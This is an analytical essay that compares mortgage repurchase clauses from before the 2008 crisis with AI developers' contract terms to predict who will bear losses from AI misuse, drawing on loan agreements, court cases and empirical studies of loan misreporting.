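# Mortgage repurchase clauses as a guide to who will bear liability for AI misuse

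## Two supply chains and the question of who bears the loss

A repurchase clause in a mortgage sale contract requires the seller to buy back any loan that turns out to differ from the seller's description of it. US banks and other loan buyers relied on these clauses in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when many lenders made home loans in order to sell them. The remedy is also called a put-back, because the buyer can put the bad loan back on the seller.

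Companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models now have a comparable problem. They sell model access to other businesses, which resell it or build products on it, and some users of those products do harm with them. AI developers' contracts place much of the legal responsibility for this harm, called misuse liability, on the businesses in between. They do this mainly through indemnities (promises to pay another party's losses from specified claims), usage policies (lists of forbidden or restricted uses) and liability caps (limits on what one party can recover from the other). The mortgage clauses have been through a crash and years of litigation, while the AI terms are only a few years old. If the two arrangements are similar enough, the history of the mortgage clauses may show who will bear losses from AI misuse.

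### From borrower to bond investor

Until the 1970s a lender that made a mortgage usually kept it, and lost money if the borrower stopped paying. Securitization then let lenders sell their loans to firms that bundled them into bonds and sold the bonds to investors. Making loans in order to sell them is called originate-to-distribute, and it passes most of the credit risk to the buyers.

For example, a borrower in 2006 wants a $300,000 mortgage and goes to an independent mortgage broker, who earns a fee for finding a lender. The broker overstates the borrower's income on the application. The lender, called the originator, approves the loan, pays out the money and then sells the loan to a loan buyer. For an ordinary mortgage, the buyer might be Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, two US government-sponsored companies that buy home loans. For a riskier loan like this one, it is more likely an investment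 bank. The bank moves the loan into a trust with many others, and the trust issues bonds. A trustee acts for the investors who buy the bonds, perhaps a pension fund, whose returns now depend on a borrower and an application they have never seen.

At each sale, the seller knew more about the loan than the buyer did. McCoy and Wachter write in *Representations and Warranties* that investors feared originators would keep their best loans, sell the rest, and hide what they knew about the loans they sold. One answer was to make the seller vouch for the loan through representations and warranties, which are contractual statements of fact about the thing being sold, with an agreed remedy if they prove false. In a mortgage sale, they cover matters like the appraisal of the house, the lender's underwriting standards and the absence of fraud, and the remedy is repurchase. Sellers often made these promises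 at every sale in the chain.

Now the borrower stops paying, and the house would sell for only $200,000. Leaving aside interest and costs, the loss is $100,000, and it falls first on the trust and its investors. If someone discovers the false income, though, the loss can pass back through the firms that sold the loan. The trustee demands that the bank repurchase the loan, the bank makes the same demand of the originator, and the originator turns to the broker, if their contract allows this and the broker is still in business. According to McCoy and Wachter, a put-back on a loan in an investment bank's bonds usually set off such a series of requests. The $100,000 loss ends up with the first firm that has nobody left to ask, or with whoever made a demand that the next firm could not pay.

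### From developer to injured third party

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, divide the AI supply chain into four positions. The developer trains the model. The deployer adapts it for a particular use, and one chain may contain several deployers, in sequence or side by side. The user generates output with the finished product. The recipient experiences the result without having had any part in producing it. "Deployer" here means any business that resells a developer's model or builds it into a product for its own users. (The European Union's AI Act uses the same word for the party that Reed and colleagues call the user.)

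Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers Anthropic's Claude models to businesses through Bedrock, a service that gives access to models from many companies. Suppose a small software firm uses Claude on Bedrock to build a tool that drafts letters and emails, and sells subscriptions to it. One subscriber uses the tool to write messages that impersonate a bank, and a retired teacher who receives one loses her savings. She is the injured third party. She never agreed to anyone's terms, and she may not know that an AI model was involved.

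Sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds made up 47 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), a Chinese-language report on a confidential share prospectus that Reuters obtained. The two platforms received about 16 cents of each dollar. Fortune (2026) describes AWS as selling Claude to its customers, but AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* names Anthropic as the seller, and a firm that uses Claude there agrees to Anthropic's commercial terms. For Alibaba's Qwen models on the same service, AWS is the seller, and the customer accepts the model's license as an additional term. 龙 reports that Anthropic books the full price of its cloud sales as revenue on the ground that it is the principal, the party that sets the price and delivers the service. This accounting judgment does not settle who is liable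 to whom, but it fits a sale in which AWS passes on the developer's contract and collects the money, unlike a wholesale lender, which buys a loan and then vouches for it to the next buyer.

If the teacher sues Anthropic, Anthropic can turn to its contract with the software firm. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow the firm to offer products to its own users, supply the model "as is", and require the firm to defend Anthropic and pay the judgment when a claim concerns use that violates the usage policy. The software firm may have a similar arrangement with its subscribers. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents from nine AI coding tools and found a consistent tendency to shift responsibility for correctness, safety and legal compliance onto users. Cursor, Replit and JetBrains require users to indemnify them. This evidence covers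 only coding tools and their published terms, which a large customer may be able to negotiate away. Still, the pattern implies that the loss would pass again, from the software firm to the subscriber, who in this example is a swindler and unlikely to pay anyone.

The chain from Anthropic to the teacher is part of a much more complex network. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, used more than 13,000 public documents to identify relationships among about 9,700 organizations. They call a firm upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work, and downstream if it receives them. Many firms are both. Amazon distributes Claude, competes with Anthropic, and supplies chips and cloud services on which Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion over a decade. It also held a stake in Anthropic worth roughly $74 billion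 on paper, according to an April 2026 filing cited by Fortune. Cen and colleagues argue that responsibility becomes fragmented when so many organizations produce a system jointly. Private contracts between those organizations are one way to allocate that responsibility, at least among the firms that sign them.

### Which way the loss moves

A loan buyer that finds a loan defective pushes the loss back upstream to the seller, which vouched for the loan. An AI developer is itself the seller, but it vouches for very little and pushes the loss downstream to its customer. Anthropic disclaims all implied warranties. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement warrants little beyond the service conforming in all material respects to its documentation. (The archive ConductAtlas holds a later version, dated January 1, 2026.) Both developers promise to cover certain intellectual-property claims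 against their customers, so some losses move back to the developer, but misuse losses mostly do not. A true counterpart of the repurchase clause would let a deployer pass the losses from a faulty model back to the developer, but the standard terms include no such clause.

In both trades, a large company at the center assigns losses to weaker companies that deal with the public. Brokers and lenders met the borrowers, whom the investment bank never saw. Deployers know their users, while the developer often knows only the deployer. The central firm depends on other companies to choose and check people carefully, and it uses the contract to make carelessness expensive. There are exceptions in both trades. Large banks sold mortgages as well as buying them, and Amazon is not a weak firm. But Reed and colleagues observe that deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers.

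The reversal of direction weakens the usual justification for these clauses. In the mortgage trade, as McCoy and Wachter explain, the promises made the seller responsible for loan quality because the seller could ensure it more cheaply than the buyer could. The party that knew most about the loans also paid for the bad ones. In AI, Reed and colleagues point out, developers know their models' limitations and failure modes but not how customers will use them, while deployers fit the model to the settings in which harm occurs. The software firm in the example could have checked who its subscribers were, but it could do much less about Claude's readiness to write in the voice of a bank, which Anthropic shaped in training. Anthropic has less direct control after a sale through Bedrock, because AWS runs the model there. If the firm had bought access from Anthropic itself, Anthropic would also host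 the model and could change how it behaves, whereas an investment bank could not change a borrower's income after buying the loan. The argument that losses should fall on whoever can prevent them most cheaply therefore supports putting some misuse losses on the deployer, but not all of them.

The two trades also differ in who is hurt first. A mortgage loss falls on an investor inside the chain, who holds a bond and has some contractual route to a remedy. The teacher is outside the chain, and no agreement between Anthropic and the software firm binds her. She can sue either or both, and the indemnity determines only which of them repays the other afterwards. The indemnity is therefore worth no more to Anthropic than the software firm can pay, so Anthropic still bears the risk that the firm will go broke. McCoy and Wachter make the same point about mortgages, where the remedy was only as good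 as the seller's solvency.

### Five predictions

McCoy and Wachter's history suggests five predictions about AI. In each, the AI developer holds the central position that the loan buyer held in the mortgage trade. The mortgage events took more than a decade. The boom in risky lending ran from about 2003 to 2007, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were still collecting on repurchase claims in 2015. A lack of evidence in 2026 for the later stages should therefore not count for much against the comparison.

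1. *The central firm obtains a broad written promise from the weaker firm.* A typical mortgage sale agreement contained more than 50 representations, warranties and covenants. In AI, the matching evidence would be standard contracts in which most large developers make the deployer answer for its users' misuse as well as its own. Indemnities that reach only the deployer's own wrongdoing would count against the prediction, and so would a habit among developers of dropping the term whenever a customer objects. Confirmation would not prove much by itself. If sellers of ordinary software demand the same promise, its presence in AI contracts needs no explanation from mortgages.

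2. *The central firm seldom enforces the promise while business grows.* During the housing bubble there was "virtually no enforcement" of the mortgage promises, in McCoy and Wachter's words. The test for AI is whether developers ask for money. A developer that knows of a costly breach and lets the deployer off would support the prediction, and a run of indemnity demands against paying customers would refute it. Suspending an account is enforcement too, but it recovers nothing, so a count of suspensions cannot decide the matter. Nor can silence in the court records. Anthropic and OpenAI both send disputes with customers to arbitration, which is usually private, and there may have been few costly breaches to enforce.

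3. *Many of those who promised cannot pay when claims arrive together.* More than 100 nonbank mortgage lenders, operating on very thin margins, collapsed after they lost their funding in 2007. A firm is judgment-proof if it has too few assets or too little insurance to pay the damages it owes. To test the prediction one would compare deployers' assets and insurance with the likely size of the claims, and ask whether the claims would come at once. Falling house prices made mortgages fail together. A flaw in a model that thousands of deployers share might do the same in AI. The prediction fails if the deployers with the greatest exposure turn out to be large or well insured, or if claims come singly over many years.

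4. *Losses return to the central firm through courts and regulators.* After the crash, the federal regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac sued 18 financial institutions over mortgage bonds that the two companies had bought. The evidence to look for in AI is a judgment, settlement or fine that a developer pays for harm done through a deployer's product and cannot recover from the deployer. Suits over a developer's own chatbot are weaker evidence, since no deployer stands in between and no indemnity has failed. Courts that dismiss developers from such cases would count against the prediction, as would deployers that reimburse them in full.

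5. *The central firm then restricts whom it deals with.* Large banks, citing the need to avoid future put-backs, withdrew from government-insured lending or set stricter credit standards than Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac required, and thinly capitalized lenders took over much of the business. The fit with AI is loosest here. These banks had sold loans as well as bought them, and the people they are known to have turned away were borrowers, not brokers. A developer that responded to a costly claim by demanding proof of insurance, dropping small resellers or refusing whole lines of business would still be doing much the same thing. The order of events matters. Restrictions that developers adopted before they had suffered any losses, or for reasons of security, export law or competition, would lend the prediction no support.

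## How repurchase clauses returned bad loans to brokers and lenders

A put-back began with the Mortgage Loan Purchase Agreement, the contract by which a lender sold its loans. In November 2005, near the height of the boom, Wells Fargo Bank and a Citigroup company signed one to cover a series of sales. Citigroup and Wells Fargo's *Master Mortgage Loan Purchase Agreement* (2005) left the price and the list of loans to separate documents for each sale, and set out what would happen if a loan was not as Wells Fargo had described it. Fremont Investment & Loan and SG Mortgage Securities' *Mortgage Loan Purchase Agreement* (2006) did the same for about $944 million in loans, which the California lender Fremont had sold and two SG companies were turning into bonds. The two contracts have the same structure but differ on points that could decide who paid for a particular bad loan.

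### The purchase agreement, step by step

Wells Fargo made 56 representations and warranties, or warranties for short. Seven concerned the bank and the sale as a whole, for instance that Wells Fargo was solvent and had not picked the loans in a way that hurt Citigroup. The other 49 applied to every loan, so a sale of 1,000 loans contained 49,000 statements that could be false. Fremont made 92 warranties about each loan. Many ruled out loans that some state classes as high-cost. A few set numerical limits: a credit score of at least 500, no borrowing beyond the value of the house, and a debt-to-income ratio (monthly debt payments as a share of income) of at most 60 percent unless the loan schedule disclosed otherwise.

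Most disputes concerned a handful of these warranties, according to McCoy and Wachter. The seller typically promised that the loans were as described, that they were legal, that they met the agreed underwriting standards and that nobody had misrepresented anything. It also promised that borrowers had not fallen behind on payments and would not do so in the first three months. Inflated appraisals prompted some demands too. The warranties overlapped, so a buyer that could not prove one breach might be able to prove another. If a broker overstates a borrower's income, for example, the debt-to-income ratio in the seller's data is wrong, someone has made a misrepresentation, and the loan may well fail the underwriting standards.

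In the pre-crisis agreements that McCoy and Wachter describe, a false statement was a breach even if the seller did not know, and could not have known, that it was false. An originator that examined a forged payslip with due care and believed it therefore owed as much as one that had helped forge it.

A warranty's wording could soften this rule. Wells Fargo promised flatly that neither it nor the borrower had committed fraud, but for appraisers, builders and everyone else involved in making the loan, it promised only that it knew of none. That second group would include brokers, so if a broker inflated a borrower's income without the borrower's help or Wells Fargo's knowledge, Citigroup would have had to rely on some other warranty, such as the flat promise that the loan data were true. Fremont's fraud warranty covered appraisers whether or not Fremont knew of the fraud, and Fremont also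 promised that the underwriting documents contained no falsification.

Both contracts also let the buyer demand repurchase only if the breach "materially and adversely" affected the loan's value or the buyer's interest in it. *Fintech Flash* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Goodwin, describes this test as central to the remedy and places the burden of proof on the buyer. In its example, a lender overlooks one of the borrower's debts and understates the debt-to-income ratio by a quarter of a point, but the corrected ratio is still within the limit. Goodwin would argue on the seller's behalf that such an error does not reduce the loan's value.

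The buyer did not have to wait for a loss, however. A complaint about loans that LaSalle had sold, as summarized by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, gives the buyer's argument that a breach makes a loan riskier and therefore worth less. On this view, a buyer could make the seller repurchase a loan whose borrower was still paying. McCoy and Wachter agree that a paper loss was enough in principle, but add that buyers generally ignored small errors until a borrower defaulted. For seven warranties, mostly about consumer-protection law, Fremont and the SG companies agreed that any breach would count as material, so the buyer did not need this argument.

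Whichever party discovered a serious breach had to notify the other promptly in writing. The seller's deadline ran from that notice or from its own discovery of the breach, whichever came first, so buyers had a reason to argue about what a seller must already have known. In *U.S. Bank National vs. DLJ Mortgage Capital, Inc* (2024), a trial decision from New York Supreme Court, the trustee argued that DLJ, a Credit Suisse company, had in effect discovered breaches because certain loan servicers, which collect borrowers' payments, knew of them. The decision also quotes an earlier ruling by New York's highest court that a trustee cannot force a seller to repurchase some loans by alleging that others in the pool were defective, which made giving notice a large task. In another DLJ case before the New York courts, the trustee's notice of December 2011 cited tests of more than 1,600 loans with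 an automated valuation model, software that estimates a house's value.

Wells Fargo had 90 days to cure a breach. It could supply a missing document, but it could not cure a false statement of income, because the warranty described the loan as it stood on the day of the sale. For fraud, the cure period mostly just postponed the payment. If Wells Fargo could not cure the breach, Citigroup could require it to repurchase the loan. If the breach came to light within 120 days of the sale, Citigroup could instead ask for a replacement loan of similar size, interest rate and length, provided Wells Fargo had one.

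Fremont and the SG companies agreed that the buyer's only remedies for a breach of warranty would be cure, repurchase or a replacement loan. Citigroup kept one further right, an indemnity for losses and legal costs from claims based on a breach. Many buyers gave up the ordinary right to sue for damages, and *Representations & Warranties, Fraud, and Risk Shifting* (Schwarcz, 2024) quotes the legal scholar Robert Miller on why this could suit both sides. To set damages, a court would have to work out what the loan would have been worth if the seller's description had been true, and subtract what it was really worth. Both figures are hard to establish, the sum at stake is seldom more than a few hundred thousand dollars, and the court would have to repeat the calculation for each loan.

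A fixed remedy avoids that work, but it can make the seller pay for much more than the loss the breach caused. Suppose a loan would have been worth $300,000 if the borrower's stated income were true, but was worth $280,000 given the real income. Damages would be $20,000. If house prices then collapse and the borrower defaults, a repurchase might cost the seller more than $100,000, mostly because of the fall in prices. The clause therefore partly insured buyers against a housing slump, if they could find a material error in the loan file. Schwarcz reports that investors had the opposite complaint, that repurchase was too weak a remedy when a large part of a pool was defective because proving the breaches cost so much, and that many alleged fraud to avoid being limited to repurchase.

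### Fannie Mae's standard terms and the private deals

Fannie Mae bought loans from approved lenders under a standard contract, the *Mortgage Selling and Servicing Contract* (2005). The contract contains only 20 warranties, but one of them is that the loan meets every applicable requirement in Fannie Mae's guides, which Fannie Mae could amend at its sole discretion. If any warranty was untrue, Fannie Mae could demand repurchase whether or not the lender had known, and the lender had 30 days to pay. The repurchase clause does not require the breach to have a material and adverse effect, and it gives the lender no period to cure the breach. Fannie Mae also kept its other remedies, including an indemnity, and in some circumstances it could withdraw its approval of the lender.

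| | Fannie Mae, July 2005 | Citigroup and Wells Fargo, November 2005 | Fremont Investment & Loan and SG Mortgage Securities, March 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranties | 20, one of which covers all the requirements in the guides | 56, of which 49 apply to each loan | 92 that apply to each loan |
| Material and adverse effect | Not required | Required | Required, but agreed in advance for seven warranties |
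| Time allowed | 30 days to pay | 90 days to cure | 60 days to cure, then five business days to pay |
| Remedies besides cure, repurchase or replacement | Indemnity and any other available remedy | Indemnity | None for a breach of warranty |

Freddie Mac's warranties were standardized too. McCoy and Wachter judge that the promises to both companies were generally stronger than those in private deals, and cheaper to litigate because the wording did not change between sales. The wording in private deals sometimes varied significantly. For example, the LaSalle contract allowed 90 days after notice, while contracts in one of the DLJ cases allowed 120. A court's ruling on one private contract might therefore be little help in interpreting another.

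The difference probably reflects bargaining power as well as drafting. A lender that refused Fannie Mae's contract lost one of the main buyers of ordinary mortgages, while Wells Fargo was large enough to insist on a less strict fraud warranty. Even Fannie Mae has since made its remedies more flexible. Under its current guide, it can choose among repurchase, an indemnity and a "make whole" payment, and it commits to a remedy in proportion to the risk, although it alone judges what is proportionate.

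### What the broker promised

The originator had its own contract with the broker who had brought in the borrower. The New York Supreme Court considered one such contract in *American Home Mtge. Corp. v MJR Equity Corp* (2008). American Home acquired loan applications from brokers and others, turned the resulting mortgages into securities and sold them to investors. In a February 2004 agreement, the mortgage broker MJR Equity promised to indemnify American Home for any loss that resulted, or allegedly resulted, from a failure to process applications as a prudent broker would. MJR also warranted that it "took the loan application and fully processed the Application Package itself."

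In October 2004 American Home lent $440,000, in a first and a second mortgage, to the buyer of a house in Brooklyn. The borrower made two payments and stopped. According to American Home, the application was full of false statements, including a forged signature of MJR's president and a title certificate that named the seller as the owner since 2000. American Home alleged that the seller had acquired the house on the day the loan closed, and that the certificate hid a quick resale at an inflated price. American Home accepted $353,745 from a short sale, in which a lender lets a house be sold for less than the debt. That left $86,255 of the principal unpaid. With foreclosure and other expenses, American Home put its loss at $121,451.

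MJR answered that it had seen no sign of fraud. It had submitted a credit report, a certified appraisal and a title company's report, and its former president testified that brokers customarily accepted a loan officer's completed file as truthful. The court held MJR in breach because the file had come from an outside loan officer, so MJR had not processed it "itself." That was enough for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial), and the court did not need to decide whether MJR should have noticed signs of fraud. It left the amount of damages to a referee. MJR had meanwhile brought its own claim against the loan officer.

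The clauses the court quotes do not require MJR to buy the loan. An indemnity may have suited a broker better, because a firm that repurchases a loan must pay the whole price at once and then wait to sell the house, while a firm that indemnifies the lender pays only the shortfall. The indemnity could still cover many kinds of loss. Stockton's *Mortgage Broker Agreement* (2022), a lender's standard form from well after the crisis, defines damages to include direct and indirect losses, penalties, interest owed to others, and the fees of lawyers, accountants and expert witnesses. Stockton's *Correspondent Loan Purchase Agreement* (2022), its form for buying finished loans from other lenders, repeats this definition word for word, so a broker and a small lender that sells finished loans are exposed to the same kinds of loss. Plaza Home Mortgage's *Master Wholesale Broker Agreement*, another lender's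 form, makes the broker responsible for ensuring that every loan it submits complies with the agreement and the lender's guide.

Some contracts gave the buyer a claim for an early payment default, without any proof of a false statement. An early payment default is a failure to pay soon after the loan is made, which Stockton's broker form defines as falling 60 days behind within a set period. The term was in use before the crisis too. A settlement signed by the FDIC (2009), the US agency that had taken over the failed bank IndyMac, records that IndyMac had demanded repurchase or indemnity from the lender Mortgage Network for either a breach of warranty or an early payment default. A borrower who stops paying almost at once probably could not afford the loan or never meant to repay it, and the buyer did not have to find out which.

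The early payment default clause is the part of the mortgage contracts that most resembles an AI deployer's promise to answer for its users. Most mortgage warranties described facts already fixed on the day of the sale, many of which a careful seller could have checked. A promise about the first payments made the seller answer for what the borrower did after the sale. This exposure lasted only a few months, whereas a deployer's users can misuse a model for as long as they have access to it.

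### One bad loan on its way back to the broker

A common formula set the repurchase price at the unpaid principal plus accrued interest and advances, which are sums the servicer has paid out on the loan, such as property taxes. On the $300,000 mortgage for which a broker overstated the borrower's income, the borrower might owe $9,000 in interest by the time the trustee discovers the false figure, and the servicer might have advanced $6,000. The repurchase price would then be $315,000.

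The investment bank pays the trustee this sum and recovers it from the originator, which now owns a loan that nobody is repaying. The originator forecloses and sells the house for $200,000, keeping $195,000 after selling costs. Its loss is $120,000, which it claims from the broker under the indemnity, perhaps with legal fees on top. If everyone pays, the investors, the bank and the originator recover their losses, and the broker loses $120,000 on a loan that earned it a fee of a few thousand dollars.

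Each demand in this chain depended on a separate contract, and the contracts did not always match. Schwarcz, who has been an expert witness in many of these cases, notes that the bank that assembled a pool passed on "some or all" of the originators' warranties. Suppose a bank bought loans on Wells Fargo's terms and sold them on Fremont's terms. If an appraiser had inflated a house's value without the lender's knowledge, the bank would have breached its fraud warranty to the trust but had no matching claim against the lender. Unless the false value also breached some other warranty, the bank would bear the loss.

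Some banks protected themselves against this. Fremont gave its warranties directly to both SG companies, and the contract let the second assign its rights to the trustee, who could then claim against Fremont without going through SG. The SG company that had bought the loans from Fremont repeated most of the warranties, but only on condition that Fremont's were true. In effect, it took responsibility for problems that arose after Fremont's sale and left Fremont responsible for how the loans had been made. Credit Suisse accepted much more risk in a 2007 deal of nearly $900 million that later came before the New York courts. Other lenders had made all but about 2,000 of the 15,615 loans, yet DLJ, the Credit Suisse company, itself gave warranties about the loans to the trust.

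### Why buyers made the seller pay

The economic case for the clause is that an originator can check a loan more cheaply than a buyer can, largely because it sees the loan earlier. The originator has the application, can telephone the employer, and can refuse to lend. A buyer sees the loan after the money has gone out, as one line in a file of thousands, and can only refuse to buy it. Under both the Wells Fargo and the Fremont agreements, a buyer kept its full right to demand repurchase even if it had not examined the loan files, so it did not have to pay to repeat the originator's checks.

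The clause was meant to give the originator a financial reason to check applications. Suppose a call to the employer costs $100, and one application in a hundred contains a false income that the call would reveal. If each of these loans eventually fails with a loss of $120,000, the call prevents an average loss of $1,200 per application, far more than it costs. An originator that sells its loans without any warranty gains nothing from the call, since the buyer bears the loss. With a repurchase clause, the originator bears the loss, so it makes the call.

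The same reasoning applies to the broker, who is even closer to the borrower. It also explains why American Home wanted MJR to process each file itself. A broker that buys a finished file knows little more about the borrower than the lender does, so its promise gives the lender another party to sue but little extra information.

Low checking costs do not justify contract terms that make an originator pay for a lie that no reasonable check would have revealed, or for a fall in house prices. The better defense of those terms is that they save money on disputes, because a court need not determine what the seller knew or how much of the loss the breach caused. They also discourage a seller from passing on loans that it suspects are bad. But they make the seller an insurer, and neither a broker nor a thinly funded lender is an obvious choice for that role.

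*Securitization Reform* (Zuckerman, 2011) argues that whoever bears the remaining risk is best placed to monitor lending standards, but that the cost of contracting among the many firms in a long chain makes it hard to identify who that is. It proposes stronger warranties and more explicit disclosure, so that the firms assembling the bonds would have to decide in advance who bears that risk.

The calculation also assumes that every bad loan comes back. If the buyer finds the breach and collects in only some cases, the originator's expected saving shrinks in proportion. At one case in twelve, the $1,200 falls to $100, which is what the call costs. Below that rate, an originator that cares only about money stops calling. Buyers rarely enforced the clauses during the boom, and the real rate was probably far below one in twelve.

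## Why the clauses did not keep bad loans out of the market

Until 2007 buyers returned few bad loans to the lenders that had made them, although their contracts gave them a clear right to do so. McCoy and Wachter begin their explanation with house prices.

### Rising prices hid the defects

Suppose a borrower took out the $300,000 mortgage with the overstated income in 2004, on a house worth $320,000. A year later the house is worth $350,000 and the borrower cannot keep up the payments. The borrower can sell the house or refinance, taking out a new loan to pay off the old one. Either way the trust gets its $300,000 back, so nobody has a reason to open the loan file.

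The stated income was still false, and in principle the trustee could have demanded repurchase. But it would have had to pay people to check thousands of files in order to return loans that were costing investors nothing. A repurchase clause works like a put option, the right to sell something at a fixed price, which is worth little while the thing would sell for as much elsewhere. Holders will use that right once prices have fallen, but, as McCoy and Wachter write, "No one will exercise a put option when prices are rising."

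The boom therefore removed both the loss and the usual signal that a loan needed checking. It also misled the people who estimated risk. House prices rose almost everywhere in the United States between 1997 and 2005, when subprime lending (lending to borrowers with poor credit records) grew most. McCoy, Pavlov and Wachter (2009), in *Systemic Risk Through Securitization*, point out that few borrowers default when they can sell at a profit, so lenders learned little in those years about how the loans would perform in a slump.

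In July 2005, 5.63 percent of subprime adjustable-rate mortgages were at least 90 days overdue or in foreclosure. The share was 8.16 percent a year later, 14.63 percent in July 2007 and 20 percent in December 2007. National house prices did not start falling until around the start of 2007, so the share began to increase while prices were still rising. Loan buyers started making more repurchase requests in 2006, though requests remained modest. The rating agency Fitch traced them mainly to early payment defaults, which buyers could usually prove from the payment record alone.

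The wait was often much longer for other defects. McCoy and Wachter note that too often the people responsible were long gone by the time anyone made a claim, so the clause did little to deter them.

AI misuse has no close equivalent of a rising house price. The retired teacher loses her savings on the day she sends the money, however well the AI business is doing, but a developer may not hear of the loss. So if developers seldom enforce their indemnities, the cause is more likely to be undetected harm or a wish to keep customers than a rising market that offsets the loss.

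### Trusting investors and careful lenders

Investors could have made up for the lack of enforcement by checking the loans themselves, but McCoy and Wachter argue that the clauses made them less likely to do so. The rating agencies advertised that they reviewed the warranties in every private deal. After the crisis, government investigators and the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, concluded that investors had trusted the warranties too much. An investor who believes that sellers will pay for bad loans may see inspection as a waste of money. But sellers pay only if someone inspects the loans and finds the breaches.

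This is the least certain part of McCoy and Wachter's account. They say only that the clauses "may" have led to less screening, and they do not measure how much less checking investors did. The rating agencies' advertising shows that someone thought the warranties would help sell bonds, but not how many investors bought because of them.

Competition added to the problem. A lender that insisted on proof of income lost borrowers to rivals that didn't, and those rivals could still sell their loans. McCoy, Pavlov and Wachter argue that lenders that kept their standards were crowded out of the market. They reproduce figures showing how standards for subprime adjustable-rate loans slipped between 2002 and 2006. The share of loans with full documentation fell from 67 to 55 percent, and the share with a second mortgage on the same house rose from 4 to 31 percent. Average borrowing against the house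 rose from 81 to 87 percent of its value. Yet the extra interest that subprime borrowers paid over prime borrowers shrank from 3 percentage points to 2.

Lenders broke even simple promises, such as a cap on the size of the loan relative to the house's value. A lender that kept its promises would certainly lose business now to avoid a repurchase demand that might never come. Even a lender that expected the demands had some reason to follow its rivals if it would otherwise go out of business first. This pressure does not depend on house prices, so it could carry over to AI more easily. A deployer that vets its users carefully may lose them to a less careful competitor.

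### How many loans the sellers misdescribed

Several economists have measured how often sellers' descriptions of loans were false. *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries* (Piskorski, Seru and Witkin, 2015) compared the loan data that investors received with credit-bureau records, which could reveal a second mortgage that the seller had left out. It found false information about the borrower's housing equity, the part of the house's value not owed to lenders, in 7 to 14 percent of loans. The misreported loans defaulted at a rate 70 percent higher than similar loans. The problem appeared in bonds from every reputable intermediary, and Piskorski, Seru and Witkin think it probably arose late in the chain. If so, careless or dishonest brokers were not the main source of these errors.

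In *Who facilitated misreporting in securitized loans?*, Griffin and Maturana (2016) looked for three problems in loans sold outside the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac system: unreported second mortgages, investment properties described as the borrower's home, and appraisals that overstated the house's value. About 48 percent of the loans had at least one of these problems, and those loans were 51 percent more likely to become delinquent. Misreporting was about as common in loans with full documentation as in those with little.

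Most of the 48 percent depends on the appraisals. *Ten Years of Evidence* (Griffin 2020), a survey of the research, puts unreported second mortgages at about 10 percent of loans and false claims of owner occupancy at about 7 percent, so about 31 points must come from appraisals alone. Griffin and Maturana looked for inflated appraisals by comparing appraisals with computer estimates of the houses' values. That is weaker evidence than a second mortgage on a borrower's credit record, though Griffin reports that the computer estimates were considerably more accurate than the appraisals.

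The second mortgages are also better evidence about deterrence. In two-thirds of the cases where the seller had not reported a second mortgage, the same originator had made both loans. The originator had the missing fact in its own records, so it cannot have been fooled by a broker or a forged payslip. The threat of repurchase did not stop these originators from passing on descriptions they could have known were false.

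Investment banks often knew the facts as well. They paid outside firms to test loans before buying them, but Griffin writes that they let loans that had failed the tests into the pools. Griffin's sources are the official US inquiry into the crisis and statements that banks agreed to in settlements. The banks seem to have used the test results to get a lower price from the originator. A bank that did this had already been partly compensated for the bad loans, so it had less reason to send them back. The originators that misreported most gained market share fastest until 2006, so their customers evidently did not punish them much.

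Griffin has a stake in the subject, since he owns one firm that has advised the US Justice Department on mortgage fraud and another that is suing banks over it. His broader conclusion that fraud was central to the crisis depends on his judgment, unlike the banks' admissions. He acknowledges that most studies in the field cannot firmly establish cause and effect.

### Brokers, and weaknesses that nobody had to hide

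*Liar's Loan?* (Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil, 2014) uses the complete records of one large US mortgage bank to follow all 721,767 loans it made between January 2004 and February 2008, with payment histories up to January 2009. The bank went from making about 20,000 loans in the first half of 2004 to more than 154,000 in the second half of 2006. This growth came mainly through brokers and other third parties, who by then were bringing in 94 percent of the loans. The bank sold more than 85 percent of its loans.

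Loans from brokers with long-term, nearly exclusive ties to the bank were 10.6 percentage points more likely to become delinquent than loans the bank made directly. Loans from independent brokers, who earned commissions and could take an application to any lender, were another 3.7 points more likely to become delinquent. Roughly three-quarters of the gap between independent brokers and the bank came from characteristics the bank could see, such as credit scores, income and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. The bank knew that brokers were bringing it weaker borrowers, but it accepted them and charged them almost no extra interest.

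A loan to a heavily indebted borrower with a poor credit score does not breach the contract if the seller reports both facts and the agreed standards allow the loan, so the buyer cannot use the repurchase clause to return it. Buyers who loosened those standards gave up the right to return the loans they newly allowed.

Low-documentation loans, for which the lender did little or nothing to verify the borrower's finances, became delinquent more often than fully documented loans, by 5 to 8 percentage points. The information in the bank's files explained little or none of this gap. Jiang and colleagues estimated what each borrower probably earned and treated any stated income above that as a sign of exaggeration. They attribute up to about half of the gap among broker loans to false incomes. A warranty against misrepresentation did cover these loans, but the bank had chosen a product that made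 false incomes easy to report and hard to detect. Such loans made up 70 percent of the bank's lending, against about 20 percent in a large national database, so the figures probably overstate the problem at an ordinary lender.

Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) concluded in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* that lenders had screened borrowers less carefully when they could sell the loans more easily. They compared loans on either side of a credit score of 620, because buyers followed a rule of thumb that made them more willing to take loans to borrowers who scored at least that much. A borrower who scores 621 should be almost exactly as risky as one who scores 619, but among low-documentation subprime loans, those just above the line defaulted more often. An early draft, quoted in the blog post *Securitization Means Loss Of Information* (2009), associated a doubling of the volume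 of loans sold with about 20 percent more defaults.

Bubb and Kaufman (2011) dispute this reading, arguing that lenders used 620 as their own cutoff for deciding how closely to examine an application, so defaults would jump there whether or not the loans were easier to sell. Keys and his co-authors replied that Bubb and Kaufman had wrongly mixed private deals with sales to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and that the 620 rule of thumb applied only to low-documentation loans. The finding is therefore fairly narrow even if it is right.

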